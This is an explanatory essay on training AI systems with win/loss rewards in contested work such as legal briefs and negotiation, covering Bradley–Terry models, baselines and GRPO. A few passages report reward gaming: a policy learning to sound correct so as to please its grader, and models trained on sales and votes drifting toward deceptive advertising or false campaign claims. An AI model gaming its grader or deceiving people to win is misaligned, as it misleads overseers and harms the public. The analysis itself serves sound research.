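# Training AI on wins and losses that depend on opponents and judges

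## What a win measures, and why it is used as a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. In contested work, the obvious score is the result, such as whether a lawyer wins a motion, what price a negotiator gets, what share of the vote a candidate receives, or whether a seller makes the sale. Each result depends on how well somebody worked, how strong the other side was, and what the judge, voter or buyer happened to prefer, so a system trained on results learns from all three factors.

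Suppose a language model drafts legal briefs in two unrelated lawsuits. The first brief is careful, with accurate citations and a full reply to the strongest objection. But opposing counsel is a specialist who finds the one precedent that weakens its argument, the judge rarely grants this kind of motion, and the motion fails. The second brief is thinner and omits an argument that any experienced lawyer would have made. But the other side files only a four-page response on the last day, the judge grants most motions of this kind, and the motion succeeds. If the training score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the model becomes more likely to write briefs like the second and less likely to write briefs like the first.

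AI drafting is already common in at least some courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of it in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. (A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, not a brief.) Such estimates depend heavily on how the detector is calibrated. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

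### How a reward trains a model

Training changes a *policy*, the rule (here a language model) that chooses what to do or say in each situation. One complete attempt at a task by the policy is a *rollout*: a whole brief, say, or a negotiation from opening offer to deal or breakdown. The rollout earns a *reward*, which is a number, and an *update* then adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely. Bista, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a simple form of the update for a language model:

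$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the task, y_t is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word), and π is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to that token after the ones before it. R is the reward for the whole rollout, and b is the *baseline*, the result expected before the action. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the baseline as a reference point that the trainer subtracts from the reward so that only the surplus counts. If half of all motions succeed, b is 0.5. Every token of the careful losing brief, including its accurate citations, then gets a push of −0.5, and every token of the thin winning brief gets +0.5.

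This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests. Such a check uses almost no resources and returns the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that it is hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". That condition can fail even in programming, since code may pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

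*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the win or loss of a game as a verifiable reward, alongside mathematics, code and formal logic. This is right for chess, because the rules determine who won. A legal motion also has only two outcomes, granted or denied, but a person decides between them, and a different person might have decided otherwise. In that respect, a verdict is closer to a preference label, which records which of two answers someone liked better, than to a passed test.

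### The parts of a result

The result of a contest depends on five things: the merits, the quality of the work, the strength of the opponent, the preferences of the decider, and chance. The *merits* are the strength of the case, product or position before anyone argues for it. The *decider* is whoever determines the result, whether a judge, jury, voter, buyer, audience or AI grader.

| | Merits | Quality of the work | Opponent | Decider | Chance |
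|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | The facts and the law | Research, briefs, questioning of witnesses | Opposing counsel | Judge or jury | A key witness falls ill |
| Negotiation | What the item is worth, and each side's alternatives | Offers, questions, timing | The counterparty | The counterparty | A rival bid arrives midway |
| Elections | The candidate's record, the state of the economy | Speeches, advertising, canvassing | The rival campaign | Voters | A storm on polling day |
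| Markets | The product or asset | The pitch, or the choice of what to buy | Competing sellers or traders | Buyers, or the traders whose orders set the price | A shortage elsewhere |

In negotiation, the counterparty both opposes the deal and decides on it. A refusal may come from skilful bargaining or just a stubborn temperament, and the record of the talks may not be enough to tell which.

A *decider's taste* is the part of the choice that differs from what other competent deciders would choose on the same material. If one judge marks down any brief over twenty pages and colleagues do not, that is taste. But if every competent judge would reject a brief for false citations, a rejection on that ground reflects the work. A policy can learn taste but not chance, because taste is stable and the same judge will dislike the next long brief too.

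A judge's taste can have a large effect on who wins. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a nonpartisan project that compiles US government data, compares immigration judges within the same court over six years. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%. Some of that gap may come from differences in the cases, and TRAC says only that judicial philosophy explains such disparities "at least in part".

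An experimenter has to hold the merits of a case constant to isolate the advocate's contribution. Ordinary litigation doesn't allow this, because each case goes to court once, with one set of lawyers. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a test that does. The researchers took the facts and legal issues from real appeals on which the judges had split, and had one of four language models, some stronger than others, write the best arguments for each side. They could then see whether AI judges favoured certain advocates regardless of the merits. Split decisions are useful here because even poor advocacy may win when one side's case is overwhelming.

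### Three signals and two difficulties

A trainer who wants a model to write better briefs can choose among three kinds of score.

An *outcome reward* is a score computed only from the final result, such as a verdict, a price, a vote share or a return. For the brief, it is 1 if the judge grants the motion.

A *process reward* scores the steps taken or the reasoning shown, either without waiting for the result or in addition to scoring it. For example, the brief might earn a point for each cited case that exists and supports the claim. These scores are often based on a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a person or model scores one by one. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) built rubrics that score legal answers on style, legal elements (such as facts, statutes and decisions) and the chain of reasoning. They score the reasoning for order, completeness, correctness and lack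 of repetition.

An *expert rating* is a judgement of the quality of the work by a skilled person who did not decide the contest. For example, a retired judge might grade a brief without knowing how the motion came out. Experts can also rate work that was never part of a contest. Stanford University (2026) reports a study in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to contract-law questions, some from AI systems and some from fellow professors, and rated the AI answers significantly higher. Mixon, writing as managing attorney at a California appeal court in *The brief on my desk is good* (2026), observes that good prose used to be evidence of a lawyer's skill, because nobody could produce it without doing the thinking, but that AI has changed this. Rating legal work now takes more effort, because experts who could once rely on polished writing as a sign of quality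 have to check the substance.

Outcome rewards have two problems that need different remedies. One is *credit assignment*, which means working out which of many actions caused a result, and by how much. If a twelve-round negotiation ends in a good price, the cause may have been the opening offer or a concession in round nine. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* that with one reward per episode, "every step is credited alike". El and Zou (2025) describe the same limitation in *Moloch's Bargain* for sales pitches and campaign messages, where a single score covers the whole text even though one part may help and another may hurt.

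*Confounding* occurs when something affects both conduct and result, creating a misleading link between them. Lawyers with strong cases may file short, confident briefs, and strong cases tend to win, so a policy may wrongly learn that brevity wins cases. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the observed contests are not a random sample of those that could have occurred. A firm that settles its weak cases and tries only its strong ones will have a good trial record regardless of its skill in court.

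More data can correct for chance but not for confounding. If a useless phrase turns up as often in losing briefs as in winning ones, its credit shrinks towards zero over enough rollouts. But if a hidden cause links the phrase to winning, the phrase keeps turning up more often in winning briefs, and more cases from the same source only reinforce the wrong lesson. The trainer then has to measure the hidden cause or break its link with the phrase, for instance by assigning cases at random.

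Baselines help with some of this. Bista explains that trainers often sample several answers to the same problem and score each relative to the group, because a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem but poor for easy arithmetic. The comparison removes the difference in difficulty. The same method would remove the effects of a case's merits, the opponent and the judge from the scores of legal briefs, provided that all the briefs in a group faced the same ones. A simulator can arrange that, but a real court will not hear the same motion repeatedly.

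### Doing the work well and prevailing

A win/loss signal conflates two aims a trainer may have, which are to make a model good at the work and to make it win with this particular judge.

Aristotle drew this distinction in *Rhetoric*. He wrote that the function of the art is "not simply to succeed in persuading" but to find the means of coming as near to success as the circumstances allow, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) interprets this to mean that failing to persuade a biased, stubborn or corrupt audience does not count against a speaker's skill, because the art cannot change those traits. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian went further in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920). He held that a speaker aims to win, but one who speaks well has fulfilled the art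 even in defeat, like a pilot whom a storm drives off course.

American courts make a similar distinction when they judge lawyers' work. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a man sentenced to death argued that his lawyer had represented him badly at the sentencing hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court required separate proof that the lawyer's work fell below a reasonable professional standard and that there was a reasonable probability of a different result without the errors. On the first question, it warned judges against hindsight, because it is "all too easy" to find a defence unreasonable after it has failed. A reviewing court must assess the conduct from the lawyer's perspective at the time.

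The Court said the test for whether the result would have been different must assume a decision-maker who applies the law impartially, and must ignore any unusual harshness or leniency in the actual judge. But a sensible lawyer takes account of who the judge is, and the Court accepted that these traits may have shaped the lawyer's strategy and may, to that extent, bear on whether the lawyer's work was reasonable.

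For an AI trainer who wants a model to do good work, a judge's dislike of long briefs is noise. It changes the reward for a reason that other competent judges would not share, so the trainer wants to average it out or subtract it. If the trainer instead wants the model to win before that particular judge, the dislike is part of the task, like a filing deadline, and a model that ignores it is worse at the job.

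Which of the two a policy learns depends partly on the set-up. A policy trained with many judges, with no information about which one it faces, can learn only what works across the group. If the policy is given the judge's name, it can tailor each brief to that judge. If a single AI grader decides every rollout, the grader's preferences bias every reward in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the bias.

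Winning can also differ from quality because deciders share a weakness, which is not a matter of taste in the strict sense. If nearly all jurors respond to a confident tone or to slander of the other party, a policy can win before nearly all of them without doing better work. Aristotle criticised earlier teachers of rhetoric for dwelling on such devices. Quintilian was more tolerant, and thought that judges "often have to be tricked" to keep them from error. Someone who trains on wins in effect accepts these methods, as Quintilian did, but without his requirement that the speaker be a good person with a just case.

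### The case for training on results

Results are cheap because courts, electorates and shops produce them whether or not anybody is training a model, whereas a law professor's time costs money and a rubric takes skilled people to write. Results are also hard to dispute, since a buyer either signed or did not, and an election was either won or lost. The alternatives are less reliable than they look. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining outcome rewards with process rewards, points out that the models that usually supply process rewards are themselves trained, so they can be biased and exploited. Bista describes the typical failure, in which a policy learns to sound correct because its grader rewards steps that look plausible.

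*Strickland* also offers an argument against the rubric. The Court refused to lay down detailed rules for defence lawyers because no set of rules could cover the variety of circumstances or the range of legitimate decisions. It added that an omission that is unprofessional in one case may be "sound or even brilliant" in another. If that is right, a checklist will sometimes penalise the best move available, while an outcome reward leaves the policy free to find it.

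Clients usually pay for the result. A company wants sales and a candidate wants votes, and El and Zou expect these incentives to push developers quickly towards training models to deliver them. A defendant before a hostile judge gains little from a lawyer who would have impressed only other judges. For such clients the win is close to being the goal itself, and *What Broke & Why* considers a checkable reward hard to game under that condition. But as El and Zou also note, the harm from a deceptive advertisement or a false campaign claim typically falls on the public, and the organisation that deployed the model may answer for it only if a court finds it liable.

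The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality with little noise, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wins have some of these properties more than others. Everyone can agree on who won and still dispute whose work was better, so wins only partly meet the first condition. Real courts are slow and hard to use in bulk, since a ruling may take months, but simulated judges can give many verdicts quickly. Prices and vote shares already measure degrees of success, and averaging many verdicts can do the same. Noise is the most serious problem for anyone who wants good work, because the opponent, the judge and luck all affect the result even when the brief stays the same.

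## How many results it takes to separate skill from opponent and judge

The *Bradley–Terry model* is a standard way to remove the opponent's strength from a record of wins and losses. It gives each competitor one number for strength and predicts each contest from the two competitors' numbers. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Elo ratings, which chess players still use, are closely related.

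If two competitors have strengths $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, the probability that i beats j is

$$P=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

so a competitor three times as strong as the opponent wins 75% of the time. The logarithm of strength, called *skill* here and written s, is easier to work with:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=s_i-s_j$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of winning, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even contest, +1 means a 73% chance of winning, and −1 means 27%. The sum can include further terms for other influences on the result.

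### Adding the merits and the decider

Suppose advocate i represents the claimant against advocate j, in case c, before judge k. The extended model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=s_i-s_j+m_c+d_k$$

The merits term m is positive if the merits favour the claimant, and the decider term d is positive if the judge leans towards claimants. Both change sign for an advocate who represents the defendant. The model needs no term for chance because it predicts the probability of a verdict rather than the verdict itself. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version that adds home advantage in sport, or an item's position in a list, to the sum in the same way.

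The decider term can be much larger than the others. The two San Francisco immigration judges with such different asylum grant rates are about 6.5 log-odds units apart, and even a small part of that gap could exceed the difference between a good lawyer and an average one.

*Maximum likelihood*, the usual method for fitting the model, finds the values that make the recorded results most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one row per contest, containing +1 for the claimant's advocate, −1 for the defendant's, an entry for the judge, and the result. In the fitted model, each advocate's expected number of wins across their contests equals their actual number. Two advocates who each won 50 of 100 contests therefore get different skill estimates if one faced stronger opponents.

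The model can also compare advocates who have never met. If A beats C in 60% of contests, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If C also beats B in 60%, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A should beat B about 69% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model follows from this multiplication rule, which Good proposed in 1955.

### The number of contests needed

Suppose training improves a model's legal briefs by 0.2 in log-odds, so that it wins 55% of evenly matched contests instead of 50%. A law firm would be glad of such a gain, but it is hard to see in the results. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of contests needed to detect it:

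$$N\ge\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here p₀ is the old win rate, 0.50, and p₁ is the new one, 0.55. The value 1.96 sets the false alarm rate of a two-sided test at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a real gain. The answer is about 780 contests, assuming the trainer knows the baseline is exactly 50%. To compare two policies whose win rates are both unknown, the trainer needs about 1,560 contests for each, or more than 3,100 in all.

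The requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of contests:

| Gain in log-odds | Win rate, up from 50% | Contests against a known 50% baseline | Contests per policy when comparing two | Information per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,140 | 6,280 | 0.0005 bits |
| 0.2 | 55% | 780 | 1,560 | 0.002 bits |
| 0.4 | 60% | 200 | 400 | 0.007 bits |
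| 1.0 | 73% | 35 | 70 | 0.04 bits |

The last column measures how much one result reveals about which of the two policies produced it. If a brief is equally likely to come from the 50% policy or the 55% policy, learning only that it won raises the probability that the better policy wrote it from 50% to 52.4%, and learning only that it lost lowers it to 47.4%. On average, one result provides about 0.002 bits of information, so even 500 results together provide less than the one bit needed to identify the policy with certainty.

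These figures are for proving an improvement. Training doesn't require proof, because chance errors tend to cancel over many rollouts while a consistent advantage accumulates. But the weak signal still makes learning slow and expensive, especially since a single score may cover a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out.

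Comparing language models also takes many repeated games. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, matched ten open-weight models against one another in five games from economics and game theory. The share of model pairs they could tell apart kept rising until about 150 runs per matchup, whereas scores on question-answering tests steady after about five repeats. Some games hardly separated the models. In Colonel Blotto, where each player divides a force among several battlefields, the ten average scores ranged only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100.

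Some methods reduce the number of results needed. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) checks results as they arrive and stops once the difference between two models is statistically clear, which happens early when the gap is large. If the gap is under two points, the models are treated as equivalent. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) assumes a paired design, in which both models answer the same questions. For legal briefs, this would mean giving both policies the same case, opponent and judge.

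### When the better advocate wins less often

Unequal opponents cause a worse problem than noise. Suppose advocate A is better than advocate B by 0.2 in log-odds. B faces opponents of equal skill and wins 50% of the time. A faces opponents who are 1.0 stronger than B's, so A's log-odds of winning are 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, and A wins about 31% of the time.

With more contests, this mistaken conclusion looks more certain. By the same test, about 100 contests each are enough to show that the weaker advocate wins more often, but detecting the better advocate's real advantage against equal opponents would take about 1,560 each. This pattern is plausible in real litigation, since high stakes give both sides a reason to hire well, and it is one reason raw win rates are a poor way to rank lawyers.

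Using a single baseline for all contests carries the mistake into training. The two advocates' average win rate is about 0.405, and subtracting it gives the better one an average score of −0.095 and the weaker one +0.095. The baseline should instead depend on the opponent. An advocate with the weaker one's skill would win 27% of the time against the stronger opponents, so the better advocate's 31% is 0.04 above that baseline, while the weaker advocate's average score is zero.

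This correction depends on an accurate estimate of the opponents' strength. If the trainer estimates their advantage at 0.7 instead of 1.0, the better advocate's apparent skill is −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1, and the order is wrong again. A contest that one side wins 95% of the time also carries only about a fifth as much information about skill as an even one, so a trainer who controls the matchups should choose opponents close to the policy's own level.

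### What more results cannot settle

Some quantities remain unknown however many contests the trainer records, because different explanations predict exactly the same results. Statisticians call such quantities *unidentifiable*.

Wins and losses can't be used to compare skill between groups that share no opponents. Suppose lawyers in each of two countries argue only against others from their own country. Raising everyone's skill in the first country by five units would change no predicted result, because predictions depend only on differences in skill within each country. Fang and colleagues state that, in general, a chain of contests must connect every competitor to every other.

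Maximum likelihood gives finite skill estimates only if, however the competitors are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. An undefeated advocate violates this condition, even if a chain of matches links them to everyone else, and their estimated skill is infinite. Analysts often add a penalty for extreme values, which guarantees finite estimates. But the penalty also produces estimates when no matches connect two groups, such as lawyers from two countries, and a common form of it gives both groups the same average skill, whatever the truth.

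The estimated skill gap between two competitors can have a large error when few comparisons connect them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show that this error depends partly on the competitors' *effective resistance*, a quantity borrowed from electrical circuits. Each comparison acts like a wire, so the resistance is lower when the routes between two competitors are shorter and more numerous. Suppose A and B have never met, but each has fought 100 evenly split contests against C. The standard error of the estimated gap between A and B is about 0.28, which is more than the 0.2 gain the trainer hopes to see. If the chain runs through four intermediaries, with 100 evenly split contests at each link, the standard error is about 0.45. One remedy in simulation is to have every policy face the same few reference opponents.

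A judge's leaning is similarly hard to separate from skill. Suppose a prosecutor appears before only one judge, and that judge hears no other prosecutor. A skilled prosecutor before a neutral judge could have the same record as an average prosecutor before a friendly judge, so only the sum of skill and leaning is identifiable. The two can be estimated separately if the prosecutor also appears before other judges or the judge hears other prosecutors, provided that those contests connect to the rest of the data.

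The merits of a case are even harder to separate from skill, because a real case usually produces only one result. If each case had its own merits term, there would be as many terms to estimate as verdicts, and the merits alone could explain every win and loss. A researcher can use measured features of the cases instead, but the effect of anything unmeasured still can't be separated from skill.

A simulator can do better by running the same case repeatedly and having the advocates swap sides. Suppose that, in log-odds, the skill gap is 0.2 and the merits favour the claimant by 1.0. The better advocate wins 77% of the time when representing the claimant (log-odds of 1.2) and 31% when representing the defendant (log-odds of −0.8). The average of the two log-odds is 0.2, which equals the skill gap. The swap also cancels a judge's leaning towards claimants.

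It does not cancel a judge's fondness for a particular advocate's style. Accounting for that fondness requires an *interaction*, a term that depends on the judge and the advocate together. With 20 styles and 10 judges there are 200 combinations, and checking each for an effect of 0.2 would take 780 contests, or 156,000 in total. If a style appears before only one judge, you can't tell from any number of contests whether it is good in general or merely suits that judge.

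Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extended the Bradley–Terry model for AI judges by adding terms for the order in which the judge sees the two answers, the judge's affinity for each competitor, and answer length. They fitted the model to MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers. The judge favoured the second answer by 0.165 in log-odds, longer answers by 0.163 for each standard deviation of extra length, and models from its own provider by 0.411. This last bias is twice the skill gain that takes 1,560 contests per policy to detect.

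Even with all the data, the corrected and uncorrected rankings differ on the order of about one pair of models in ten. In simulations with 30 models and unbalanced schedules, rankings by raw win rate stopped improving well short of the true order, even with the largest samples.

Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for their affinity estimate. If GPT-4 gave every verdict, its choices could be explained equally well by favouritism towards its own family or by that family being better, so separating the two would take other judges or an added assumption. The full correction also raised the estimated ability of models from the judge's provider, although removing favouritism alone should have lowered it. The case for modelling the decider doesn't depend on this estimate, but a trainer shouldn't use it as grounds for subtracting 0.411 from any model's score.

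Judges can also differ in how reliably they tell good work from bad. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) treats this difference as a separate source of error.

### Contests without a single order of skill

In the Bradley–Terry model, competitors have a consistent order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order, and styles of advocacy or bargaining can lack one too. For example, A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A, each 60% of the time. No set of skill numbers can reproduce these *non-transitive* results.

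If all three meet equally often, the model gives them the same skill and predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong for all three pairings. If the schedule is uneven, the model ranks them. For example, if A and B meet 300 times and each meets C 100 times, A gets the highest skill because it plays most of its matches against B, the opponent it usually beats. The model then predicts that A will beat C about 53% of the time, although C beats A 60% of the time. If A and C met most often instead, C would rank first.

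*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves a similar result for Elo ratings. In a non-transitive game, the ratings still have a unique resting point, but that point depends on how often each pair of players meets. A stable rating is therefore not evidence that a single skill exists.

Ten competitors have 45 separate matchups, each with its own win probability, and the model describes them all with nine free numbers. It therefore leaves out much of what is particular to each matchup. But using so few numbers also lets it predict matchups that have never been played, which a model with a separate number for each matchup could not do.

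The assumption fails more often in some games, and at some levels of play, than in others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations among Go programs and among human chess players. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), many real games resemble a spinning top, with many cycles among middling players, few among weak ones and even fewer among the strongest. If contested professional work follows the same pattern, a single rating would separate a novice from an expert well enough, but it could mislead a trainer comparing two versions of a moderately good policy.

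Even without cycles, a single score per player may not fit the results. For example, A could beat B 60% of the time, B could beat C 60% of the time, and A could beat C only 62% of the time, when the model predicts 69%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes giving each player several numbers, which can describe both this pattern and cycles. But these scores are harder to interpret because they may not yield a ranking.

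A model that is strong in one kind of contest may be weak in another. In the games that Mammadli and colleagues ran, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score in Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, and the second-lowest in Chicken, where each player must decide whether to yield. Model size was only weakly related to overall score. One Granite model refused to yield in 96% of its rounds of Chicken, while the smaller and larger Granite models always yielded. Refusing to yield works only if the opponent yields, so a model's average score against one pool of opponents may not predict its results against another.

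### What happens when a model trains on the comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula is also a common training objective. In learning from human feedback, as Fang and colleagues describe it, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. Such a score measures how readily something wins comparisons, and it can be badly wrong as a measure of anything else.

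In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a language model that predicts the outcome of a robot's action. In a simulator, a robot arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a goal, past an object it must not touch. Each push ends in one of 12 outcomes, nine of them hazards, such as hitting the object or dropping the cube. Friction, control delay and a small position error vary, but the model isn't given their values. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these for every layout and push, so they knew the exact frequency of each outcome.

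They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on those frequencies. On unseen layouts, its estimate of the total hazard probability was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulator drew a real outcome, and a truthful judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry objective used the model's outcome probabilities as the strengths γ, and training raised the winning candidate's probability relative to the losing one's.

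The flaw is that a candidate can win by being close to what happened, even if it never happens. Suppose a cube lands on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. "Middle" beats "right" when the cube lands on the left, and beats "left" when it lands on the right. Every candidate wins half its comparisons against every other, so the objective is best satisfied by giving each a probability of one third, including "middle", which never occurs.

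The real model behaved the same way. With 64 comparisons per condition (a layout and a push), the probability it gave to outcomes that never occurred in that condition rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another. Across budgets from 16 to 1,024 comparisons, this probability ended up between 33% and 43%. More data didn't help because the model was approaching the objective's optimum, which the researchers had calculated before training to put 37.9% on such outcomes. A method that knew the judge's rule and learned from the same comparisons put 0.6% or less on these outcomes at 64 comparisons.

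The distorted model still usually identified the most likely outcome, so testing only its top prediction would have missed most of the damage, which appeared in the robot's decisions. When the robot kept the risk threshold chosen before this training, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. It lost 3.2 points of utility per decision compared with the method that was given the judge's rule, on a scale where a certain success is worth 100. Under new conditions, the loss was 1.3 to 1.8 points. Choosing a new threshold removed most of the loss, but doing so requires the true frequencies, which comparisons are supposed to make unnecessary.

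Some of the effect arose because four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible and all four counted as hazards. Without them, the excess probability on outcomes that never occurred was still about 29 points, but the average loss of utility fell below one point. The distortion could also help by accident. When a hazard lowered utility nine times as much as a success raised it, the distorted model scored 5 to 6 points higher than the judge-aware method at 64 comparisons because it was too cautious, although both did worse than the model before feedback.

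The main experiments cover one small language model, one simulated task and one judge whose rule was known exactly, and most settings had only two runs. Shi and colleagues did not test the common variant of preference training that keeps the policy close to a reference model. They also did not test a version of the judge-aware method that estimates the judge's rule, which a trainer working from real verdicts would need because judges and juries do not give an exact rule for their choices.

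## Methods for deciding which actions earned the result

Without its baseline, the training update described earlier is the plain *policy gradient*, also called REINFORCE, which credits every action in a won contest. For a contest with several turns, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, write it as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right],\qquad R_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$$

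Here a_t is the action at turn t, h_t is everything that came before it, and R_t is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. The discount γ, which is at most 1, shrinks later rewards.

Suppose a negotiator gets a good price in round twelve and receives its only reward, 1, in that round. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all twelve offers get a credit of 1, including a careless one in round nine that nearly ended the talks. With γ = 0.95, the last offer still gets 1, but the opening offer gets 0.57. Discounting therefore favours late actions, whether or not they mattered more.

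The credit for useless actions still cancels out over enough contests, and a baseline makes this happen faster. Subtracting a baseline b doesn't bias the update, provided that b doesn't depend on the action chosen:

$$\mathbb{E}_a\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\right]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes only the noise in the update. Suppose the model picks at random between two greetings that make no difference to the judge. A baseline equal to the model's win rate cuts the variance of the update to its choice of greeting tenfold if it wins 90% of its debates, but only halves the variance if it wins 50%.

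### Comparing attempts at the same task

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) scores several attempts at the same task relative to one another. The score of attempt i out of K is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Suppose a model writes eight briefs for the same motion, against the same opponent and before the same simulated judge, who marks each out of 100. Four of the briefs answer the other side's best objection, which any competent judge would reward with 10 points. Four are short, which this judge happens to like and rewards with 20 points. There are two briefs of each combination:

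| Brief | Mark, ordinary opponent | Mark, specialist opponent | GRPO score against either opponent | GRPO score with a panel of ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no answer to the objection | 40 | 20 | −1.34 | −1.18 |
| Long, full answer | 50 | 30 | −0.45 | +0.78 |
| Short, no answer | 60 | 40 | +0.45 | −0.78 |
| Short, full answer | 70 | 50 | +1.34 | +1.18 |

The specialist takes 20 points off every brief, so the deduction cancels exactly when the briefs are compared, but the judge's taste still affects the comparison because it helps only some of them. As a result, training makes the long brief with a full answer less likely and the short brief with no answer more likely. Increasing the number of attempts from eight to eighty would not change the scores if the judge stayed the same.

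The last column shows the scores if ten judges mark every brief and only one of them cares about length. The bonus for brevity falls to 2 points on average, and the long, careful brief now gets a positive score. Sending each brief to a different judge would require less marking, but a brief could then score well just because its judge was generous.

The comparison is cruder with wins and losses than with marks. A single win in a group of eight attempts scores +2.65, while each win in a group with four wins scores +1, so a lucky win before a hostile judge can move the policy more than a deserved win in an even contest. If all eight attempts lose, every score is zero, so a policy with a 5% chance of winning each attempt would learn nothing from about two-thirds of its groups.

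A real motion has no group of scored attempts for GRPO to compare, because the court rules on only one brief. If the policy wrote eight briefs, the scores for the other seven would have to come from a simulator or a grader. Grouping the motion with others before the same judge would bring back the differences in merits and opponents that GRPO is meant to remove.

### Subtracting luck from a single contest

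Poker researchers have a similar problem, because a hand between a program and a professional also happens only once. In a 2015 match, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result had only borderline statistical significance.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, developed a way to correct each hand for luck. Their method, the action-informed value assessment tool, needs a *value function*, a rough estimate of how many chips a player can expect to win from any position. In simplified notation, the corrected result is

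$$\hat v=\bar v+\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_a[u(h_t,a)]-u(h_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The sum covers the events whose probabilities the analyst knows: card deals and the choices of any player whose strategy is available. For each event, u(h_t, a_t) is the estimated value after the actual outcome, and the expectation is the average of that estimate over all possible outcomes. The difference is positive after bad luck and negative after good luck. The first term, v̄, is the final result averaged over the private cards the player might have held, weighted by how likely the player was to bet the same way with each.

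Burch and colleagues illustrate the method with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a small research game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and gets a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns over a public card and the players bet again. The analyst knows player 1's strategy but not player 2's. In the table below, the cards and bets follow that example, the estimates are illustrative, and the actual loss of 5 chips replaces v̄ to keep the arithmetic short.

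| Event | Average before | Estimate after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets a queen, player 2 a king | 0 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Player 1 checks (bets nothing) | −1.2 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Player 2 checks | unknown | −1.0 | none |
| The public card is a jack | −1.0 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| Player 1 checks, as it always does here | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Player 2 raises by 4 chips | unknown | −3.0 | none |
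| Player 1 calls and loses 5 chips | −3.0 | −5.0 | +2.0 |

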